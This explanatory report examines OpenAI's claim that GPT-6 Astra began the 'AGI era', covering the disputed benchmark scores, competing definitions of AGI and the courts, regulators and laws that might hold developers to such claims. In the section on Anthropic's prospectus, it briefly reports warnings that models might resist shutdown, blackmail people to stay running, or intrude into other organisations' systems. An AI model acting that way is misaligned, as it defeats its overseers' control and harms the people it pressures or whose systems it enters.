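The duration of real work is harder to reproduce in a test. Agents' Last Exam uses projects that took people weeks, but it stops each attempt after five hours of computing. Much paid work lasts months, during which clients change their minds and early mistakes cause trouble later. Examiners can't shorten such work without removing what makes it difficult. A full-length test would take months, and by then the developer might have replaced the system being tested.

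To test whether a system is "highly autonomous", examiners would have to give it the kind of goal an employee gets, let it ask questions, and count how often someone had to step in. The shortened requests in GDPval were a small step in this direction. AutomationBench goes further by making the system find the rules and the right software itself, but people still wrote the instruction.

The charter leaves open whether cost counts, but Mazeika and colleagues include it in one of their measures. They calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if a client always picks the cheapest acceptable option, whether human or AI. A system that does acceptable work but costs more than a human doesn't change the result. If examiners added the cost of checking the work, the measure would come close to what an employer wants to know, though it would cover less than the charter's definition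 does.

OpenAI has not run a test like this or published plans for one. The closest thing it has built is GDPval, which it did not include in the results tables it released with GPT-6 Astra.

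## September 2026: OpenAI's president says the AGI era has begun

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's written announcement did not make that claim.

Others had said before Brockman that AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued this in a 2023 essay, reasoning that chatbots could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains, a language model learns only to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to pick up grammar and much about the world. Agüera y Arcas thinks that a machine that has mastered language can therefore attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

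The later claims came from executives. Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported. He also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, an item from The Verge copied by techyes. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, Business Standard reported.

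| Date | Who | Definition reported with the claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Doing tasks without direct training for them | No required level of performance |
| Late 2025 | Altman | None | AGI only "might" have passed |
| 2026 | Altman | None | Days later he called it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" |
| March 2026 | Huang | None | AGI had "effectively" arrived |

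Only the 2023 claim included a definition that an opponent could test. By that definition, Astra is AGI, but the first AGI appeared years earlier.

### What Brockman said at the briefing

Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date AGI's creation to about this time, and thought "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

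Brockman's main evidence was that Astra can use a computer the way a person does. Earlier AI agents mostly depended on connectors, pieces of code that link a model to one program. Astra can work from the screen, filling in forms and moving between web pages and spreadsheets. Brockman said he had been thinking about this idea since he started at OpenAI in 2015.

Greg Brockman said he thinks OpenAI has reached AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he also left it "up to the reader to decide", according to the Washington Post's account, which Constantin relays in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

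Someone then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces Brockman's answer from The New Stack, a technology site that covered the briefing. Brockman, who had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", did not say yes or no. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term's meaning still matters, because OpenAI's promise to assist a rival depends on it.

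Brockman was less definite about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch. He said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". On this view, AGI arrives when enough people believe it has. In the Cybernews poll a month later, fewer than a quarter of the researchers thought AGI had already arrived.

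None of these accounts quotes a definition from Brockman, so the journalists supplied one. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", from OpenAI's 2023 statement, and TechRepublic used the charter's definition. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better, but the charter requires only most of it. Brockman had invited readers to decide for themselves, and they would have applied different tests depending on which article they read.

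### What OpenAI put in writing

In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and used the letters AGI only in the names of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed and does not mention AGI.

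In two later documents, OpenAI likewise neither adopted Brockman's opinion nor distanced itself from it. On 8 September its chief financial officer described Astra as "a major step forward in AI capability" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). OpenAI also revised the system card several times up to 29 September, but its list of changes covers only corrected results, clearer explanations and new products.

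Altman had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reports. Astra came out days later, according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. In January 2025, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he considered the term unhelpful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes the same change across the industry.

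Brockman and Altman may not contradict each other. Siegler thinks Brockman was in effect treating AGI as a marketing term too, and had nothing to lose by using it. If that is right, "Welcome to the AGI era" contains no information about what Astra can do.

Huang went further than either of them, posting "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. He cited OpenAI's progress over four years and congratulated the company on Astra. He also credited Nvidia's hardware and said that another 400,000 of its processors would come online, according to The Free Press Journal. He had a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained the model. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

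### 99.9% or 62.7%?

The most disputed evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. OpenAI's launch post gave 99.9%. The foundation that runs the test published two sets of results the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

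| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI had found that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

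The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget their train of thought after each move and have to reconstruct it from a notepad, while with the Provider Adapter they would remember most of it.

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the right way to compare models, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve the games. It also believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. OpenAI defends the other approach by arguing that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a system nobody uses. It adds that the two settings do not specifically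 target ARC-AGI-3.

Both arguments are good, but for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing how well companies' models perform with the same limited memory, while the Provider Adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do as customers will use it. The Provider Adapter is also closer to the conditions of the human testers, who remembered their plans between moves.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. The adapter still complicates comparisons, because another company's model needs that company's own equivalent. OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two lower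 scores came from the Standard harness. A footnote mentions Astra's different settings, but many news reports repeated the comparison without the footnote.

With the same Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the older Sol scored 7.8%, so Astra's score was still eight times as high. A better harness also helped Sol much less. In OpenAI's July experiment, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%, though on the public games, which were not used for Astra's scores. The harness therefore explains the last 37 points of Astra's result, but not most of its lead over Sol.

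The bottom row of the table is harder to explain because Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness, even though reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off, keeping the reasoning can't have produced the gain, and most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handles the record of past moves. ARC Prize doesn't report the effect of each change separately.

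Nvidia went much further, giving Claude Opus 5 a harness with elaborate memory and tools. The model cleared every level, though it had scored about 30% without the harness. If a perfect score with a helpful harness were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would have reached it too, partly through the work of Nvidia's engineers. The Provider Adapter gives the model less help. It preserves what the model has already seen and thought but adds no software to solve the games.

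ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. Both can be true because the score depends on how many actions a player takes. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, and once a player exceeds it, the score falls with the square of the ratio of their actions to the baseline. A person who finished every level but needed 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%. Even Astra's lower result is above 48%, although the sets of games differ and the human estimate comes from OpenAI.

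ARC Prize does not think either score shows that Astra is AGI. It had already said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch post as "a meaningful step change", which is compatible with co-founder Mike Knoop's statement that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

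### Scores that changed after publication

Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five figures changed on the day of the launch, according to The Next Web. The rate of false statements listed for Astra on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in advanced mathematics dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

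Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. They complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in the internal test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested requiring companies to explain any change to a published figure.

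One change, to the ARC-AGI-3 score, has a fairly innocent explanation. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's figure at maximum effort. The published version gives 99.9%, the figure at high effort, and OpenAI notes that it reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of six runs raises a model's reported score, but the worst of these six was still 96.7%. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's internal tests, such as the one for false statements.

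### The missing test of paid work

The text and tables of the launch post don't include GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software engineer, reports that the system card omits it too. TechRepublic also noticed the omission, but neither article gives a reason from OpenAI. The omission left OpenAI without a direct comparison between Astra and professionals in the occupations it had chosen for the test, though it is not evidence that Astra would do badly.

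Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, on which Astra did worse than Sol. The Next Web reports a drop of roughly 80 Elo points on what appears to be this test. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor will beat another, and a gap of 80 points means graders would prefer Sol's work in about 61% of direct comparisons. On another test, of longer office projects, Astra's rating rose by about the same amount. Neither change shows how the two models compare with a human professional.

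Astra's overall results were also less exceptional than its best ones. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, it scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI included these three scores in its own tables, although Live Science presents the index as contradicting the company. The scores count against the idea that Astra in particular began a new era. If the argument for AGI rests on breadth, it applies at least as well to Claude Fable 5.1, a rival's model that was already on sale.

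### Astra under each definition

Astra clearly meets some of the easiest definitions, but nobody has tested it properly against the demanding ones:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not tested, probably no | No physical work; many failures on difficult office tasks |
| *Levels of AGI*, level 1 ("Emerging") | Yes | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
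| *Levels of AGI*, level 2 ("Competent") or above | Not tested | No comparison with skilled adults over a wide, agreed range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten cognitive domains | Not tested | Published scores stop at GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework: above the human median in ten faculties | Not tested | No published profile of a real system |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not tested beyond games | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
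| The old contract's $100 billion profit test | Not tested | The answer depends on a forecast of profits |

OpenAI is most obviously committed to the definition in its charter. Astra has no body, so to meet that definition it would have to do well enough at computer work to make up for all the physical work it can't do. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra earned 72.6% of the available credit and took about 40 minutes per task. It also failed more than half of AutomationBench's office tasks, which are deliberately hard. These results make it unlikely that Astra outperforms people at most paid work when physical work is included.

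The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous". Business Standard judges that Astra comes closer to this than any earlier OpenAI model, but OpenAI has deliberately limited its autonomy. Astra waits for the user to approve consequential decisions, and a task in the API stops if a safety check interrupts it. The charter doesn't specify whether a system under this much supervision counts as highly autonomous.

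If "AGI" includes the lowest level in *Levels of AGI*, Brockman's claim is true, but it was already true years earlier. On OpenAI's five-stage scale, where no stage is AGI, Astra meets stage 3 because it takes actions, and it has a reasonable claim to stage 4, which is helping with invention. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra helped bring it down to 186.

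Astra's result on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues could depend on whether its notes count as long-term memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. In Codex, Astra can keep notes across long sessions and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad", and that what matters is whether it can learn from the user and adapt. A grader who agreed might give Astra points for its notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not, and Astra could then fail on this domain alone.

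Astra's best evidence is on learning efficiency. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI models. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

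Astra used experience efficiently but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for about 1,470 attempts at a game, before bonuses. Chollet's definition would also account for what Astra knew beforehand, but its score does not. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness makes a related objection to today's systems in general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would still learn and reason much better.

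Nobody has published a calculation for Astra under the old profit test. The reported wording required only the ability to earn the $100 billion, so two forecasters who agree about what the model can do could still disagree about whether it passes if one expects higher profits.

### How researchers responded

A researcher quoted by Information Age said that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". In her view, a high benchmark score shows that a system does well on that benchmark but can't establish that it belongs to a different category of intelligence. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that no one can establish whether Astra is AGI.

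Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser he had doubts because, after using Astra, he thought it still lacked a creative spark. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, was more impressed. He told Live Science that models are moving from answering questions to pursuing complex goals on their own.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, disagrees with Marcus and argues that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent". It agrees with him that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it accuses critics of moving the goalposts, and uses Marcus as its example. He helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. The complaint is fair if Marcus now treats the harder list as the meaning of AGI, but it doesn't show that Astra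 meets the easier definition. Marcus and his co-authors could settle much of this disagreement by scoring Astra on their own tests.

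## Who can hold a developer to a claim about AGI

OpenAI did not need anyone's agreement before its president called GPT-6 Astra the first AGI. Courts, charity regulators, investors and lawmakers have some power over AI developers, but most of that power does not depend on whether a system is AGI. The lack of a definition makes it harder to use any power that might.

### The courts

In 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a nine-person jury in California rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, finding that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing.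 The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the first question on the verdict form was about the filing deadline. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, jurors who found a claim too late did not have to consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, call the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". The two law professors think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

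Even a decision on the merits might have left the meaning of AGI open, because a court could resolve the three main issues without deciding whether any model was AGI. Those issues were whether Altman's and Brockman's early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated that trust by restructuring the company, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves.

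Musk's lawyers said they might appeal. The May decision was not a final judgment on the whole case, because the case has a second phase. On 19 May they asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase, which would let them appeal at once. Mondaq, writing after 10 August, reports that she had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to concern a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

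The second phase concerns competition law and false advertising, including the exclusive arrangements between OpenAI and Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. She also appointed a mediator, who must report only whether the mediation took place and whether it resolved the dispute. If the parties settle, the public may learn nothing more about what OpenAI owed to its original mission.

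A court would be more likely to have to interpret "AGI" in a dispute over a contract that used the word. Before April 2026, Microsoft could have sued if OpenAI had declared AGI and stopped its payments, but the two companies renegotiated instead. Judges in contract cases try to establish what the parties agreed to, using the wording and, if that is unclear, other evidence of what they meant. A judge could have ruled on whether Astra was AGI as OpenAI and Microsoft used the term, but the ruling would have had little bearing on whether it was AGI under anyone else's definition.

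People who believe an AI system has harmed them do not need a definition of AGI to sue. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over intellectual property, consumer protection and other matters, including one over a death. These cases concern what a product did or how the company made it. A hospital patient injured by an AI system's bad advice would have the same claim whether the system was a general intelligence or a dosage calculator.

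### Charity regulators and OpenAI's mission

In the United States, state attorneys general usually enforce charitable purposes. OpenAI negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, before it completed its reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the new public benefit corporation and special rights over its governance. Murray and Andhov conclude that the Foundation formally controls the company, but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. They think the arrangement includes some safeguards but still has significant deficiencies.

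The Foundation kept the mission "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" but the mission does not define AGI, and the definition could affect which of OpenAI's actions it covers. On a narrow reading, the mission concerns only AGI. If Astra is AGI, the Foundation must ensure that it benefits everyone, and an attorney general could ask how the Foundation is doing so. Otherwise, the duty has not yet taken effect, and other laws would govern harm from Astra. On a broader reading, the mission covers everything OpenAI does on the way to AGI, since a company that causes a disaster with an earlier system is unlikely to make a later one benefit humanity.

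The broader reading seems more sensible, because OpenAI has for years justified its products as steps towards its mission and could hardly argue that the mission did not apply to them. But an attorney general who relied on this reading would first have to argue for it, and a more clearly worded purpose would have made that unnecessary.

Anthropic's legal purpose does not depend on reaching AGI. Its 2021 incorporation document committed it to developing "advanced AI" responsibly for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, as Willison (2026) found in copies that another researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. Later versions, up to 2024, refer instead to "the long term benefit of humanity". "Advanced AI" is no more precise than AGI, but few people would deny that it includes the Claude models already on sale, so Anthropic can't postpone its duty by arguing that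 it hasn't reached a threshold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI could still argue about what counts as a benefit.

The charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI first is harder to enforce than the mission. It names no beneficiary, and a rival that had given OpenAI nothing in return would struggle to show that the promise was a contract. Brockman's claim about Astra could also make the promise obsolete, because no rival can get there first if OpenAI already has. But if Astra is AGI because of its breadth of ability, the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 qualifies equally well, and OpenAI should at least explain why the promise had not taken effect before Astra's release.

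### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus and can be liable for its contents. Anthropic made its preliminary prospectus public on 26 October 2026. In it, the company described its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity and used the term 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also told investors it could not assure them that it would achieve that purpose.

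Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus is risk factors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives specific examples. Models might resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation or get into other organisations' systems. People might misuse them to build weapons. If Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, flaws could pass to the new ones, and they might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

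Readers can understand all of these warnings without knowing what AGI is. An investor can ask whether a model has resisted shutdown, or how many weeks Anthropic spent testing it. The uncertainty is about how likely these events are, and defining AGI would not reduce it. The prospectus also connects AI progress to a business plan. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI faster, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors can track progress toward that goal through measures such as the company's R&D Automation Index, although Anthropic calculates the index itself.

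A prospectus offers the public limited protection because it exists to inform buyers of shares, and a company can satisfy them by describing a danger without reducing it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Some risks belong in both documents. Anthropic admits that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Such an accident might therefore bankrupt the company, hurting shareholders and leaving no one to compensate the victims.

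OpenAI announced its own confidential filing in June 2026, saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026). Axios expected OpenAI to make its filing public before Anthropic priced its shares, which would let investors compare the two (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The announcement did not reveal how OpenAI describes AGI to investors.

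When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its statements about AGI there will be more informative than Brockman's remarks at a briefing. People who buy shares covered by the prospectus can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If OpenAI states there that Astra is AGI, its lawyers will presumably have asked what the term means and what evidence supports the claim. If the claim appears only in interviews, OpenAI may not have been willing to risk being sued over it.

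### Why a vague claim is hard to challenge

American securities law penalises companies for false or misleading statements about important facts, such as a wrong revenue figure. Opinions are harder to challenge, because someone can sincerely hold an opinion that turns out to be wrong. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about statements in a company's share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court explained that an opinion can still be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Courts usually dismiss legal claims based on vague praise, known as "puffery", because reasonable investors don't rely on it.

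Statements about Astra fall at different points on this scale. The last one in this table is invented:

| Statement | What an investor would have to show |
|---|---|
| Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | The score was wrong, or the description of the test was misleading |
| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Brockman did not believe it, or left out important facts about why he did |
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | That it was a definite claim at all, and not a slogan |
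| Astra outperforms professionals at more than half of all paid work in the United States | The company had no evidence for this, or had evidence against it |

The invented statement would be the easiest to challenge because it specifies a comparison group, a threshold and a country. A developer that defines AGI precisely therefore increases its own legal risk, and it could get much of the same publicity more safely by leaving the term undefined. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to be vague.

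Leaving AGI undefined does not fully protect a company. Suppose OpenAI had secretly run a broad test of paid work, and Astra had lost to professionals in 80% of the comparisons. An executive who then told investors he believed Astra met the charter's definition would have left out a fact they would want to know. A court could find his statement misleading even if he was sincere. But the case would depend on the internal test, which investors might never learn about.

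A lawsuit over Musk's posts about Twitter shows how much easier it is to hold someone to a specific statement. In May 2022, while he was buying Twitter, Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold". Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that this post and a second one had misled shareholders, but rejected their claim of a wider scheme. The judge later set aside the finding about the second post but upheld the first. The shareholders' lawyer estimates that Musk could owe $2.6 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026), Musk filed his appeal brief on 23 November and argues, among other things, that the shareholders did not show that his statements caused their losses.

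Shareholders who sued over a claim of AGI would have more trouble proving both that the claim was false and that it caused them a loss. A court can find out whether a takeover was on hold on a given day by reading the contract and asking the people involved, but there is no comparable record of whether a system was AGI. Investors who bought at too high a price usually show a loss by pointing to a fall in the price when the truth came out. But a company can go on believing indefinitely that its model was AGI, so there may never be a day when the market learns otherwise. Shareholders would face the same difficulties if they sued Nvidia, whose shares already trade publicly, over Jensen Huang's post that "AGI has arrived."

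Shareholders can also try to enforce a company's public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against that purpose. Under Delaware's corporation statute, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $2 trillion valuation that some expect for Anthropic, 2% would cost $40 billion, so a stock-market listing would allow many more investors to sue. They would still have to show that the directors had failed to balance profit against the public purpose, and courts tend to give directors considerable freedom.

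Voting would be less useful because, as thezvi explains, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares the company issues. Even if every outside shareholder wanted Anthropic to publish a definition of powerful AI and a test for it, the founders could refuse.

### Laws based on computing power, revenue and risk

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York regulate advanced AI without using AGI as a threshold. The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI" models as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They need not match human performance, so many ordinary language models qualify. Stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply to the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

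A developer can estimate that number before training begins. A common approximation for language models is

calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the numbers a model learns and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is just over the limit. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, while two experts with the same model can disagree completely about whether it is AGI.

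Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. If a better training method let the developer build an equally capable model with a third of the calculations, the total would fall to 4 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would no longer apply. The European Commission can still place such a model in the stricter group because of its capabilities, but judging those capabilities raises some of the same difficulties as defining AGI, on a smaller scale.

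California's 2025 law SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines partly by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of very large models and concerns the risk of serious harm. Neither state requires anyone to determine whether a model is AGI.

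SB 53 also prohibits a developer of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks they pose or how it manages those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California's attorney general can therefore challenge a company that falsely claims its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Brockman's claim about the AGI era would probably fall outside the rule, because it concerned what Astra had achieved rather than how dangerous it was. Lawmakers could extend the rule to claims of AGI, but a prosecutor would then have to show what the developer meant by the term.

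The United States also has a voluntary review of models before release. According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the government had looked at Astra and found nothing to change. But the framework for these reviews expressly disclaims any power of preclearance, so a developer does not need the government's approval to release a model. OpenAI could therefore describe the outcome accurately without having any official support for its claim of AGI. The European Commission has legal powers to evaluate models, but only after they are on the market. The accord on superintelligence that six American technology companies signed at the White House later in September is also voluntary.

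OpenAI restricted Astra's release after concluding that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It blocked both business users and ChatGPT subscribers from the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI set the threshold and decided whether Astra met it, so this was not independent oversight. But the threshold concerned a specific danger and reaching it had consequences, while calling Astra AGI did not change who could use the model or how.

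### An audit for definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at a Mexican university, has proposed a way to judge definitions of AGI before anyone relies on them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sets out the procedure, called DAF-AGI. It has two parts. The first rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Can people turn it into a test whose result competent judges would agree on?
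- Does it require breadth across different fields, in a way that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's results?
- Does it specify whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what the system must match?
- Does it keep the same meaning over time, so that old results remain comparable?

The second part is an audit of the people and institutions behind the definition, with no rating. The auditor records who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who can change the definition and what they must disclose when they do. Aguilera Briones keeps the two parts separate because a company can write a technically excellent definition and still have an interest in the result.

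| Type of definition | Example | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Popular claims, in general | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels | *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
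| Learning efficiency | Chollet and the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then applies the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the first type of definition could support this claim, and only with a favourable choice of tasks. Like the kind of definition Hendrycks and colleagues use, the claim compares systems with a well-educated adult, but it omits their requirement that a system match that adult in every domain. This exposes a weakness in many such claims, though the evidence comes from systems of 2024 and 2025.

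Some of the ratings are doubtful. Aguilera Briones rates the charter "partial" for autonomy on the grounds that it states no position, but the charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". "Partial" may still be right, since OpenAI never explained how autonomous a system must be. The "high" for the testability of the ARC benchmarks is harder to defend. Under the framework's own rule, a system can pass a definition only if it is possible to fail it, and ARC Prize has never set a score that counts as AGI. Judges who agreed on a system's score could still disagree about whether it had passed.

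Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, assigned all the ratings and designed the demonstration. The author acknowledges this and calls the result a plausibility argument, not a validation. A next step would be for other people to rate the same definitions independently. They would need to match much more than half of the author's ratings for the agreement to mean anything. Thirteen of the 25 ratings are "partial", so someone who wrote "partial" every time without reading the definitions would match 52% of them.

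The audit questions are more useful than the ratings because most of them have factual answers. They are also quick to apply to the claim about Astra, which came without a definition. OpenAI could gain from the publicity before a stock-market listing. Nobody certified the result, outsiders had no way to appeal it, and OpenAI could change its meaning without telling anyone. These answers do not show that the claim was false, but a government official considering a decision based on it would have good reason to wait.

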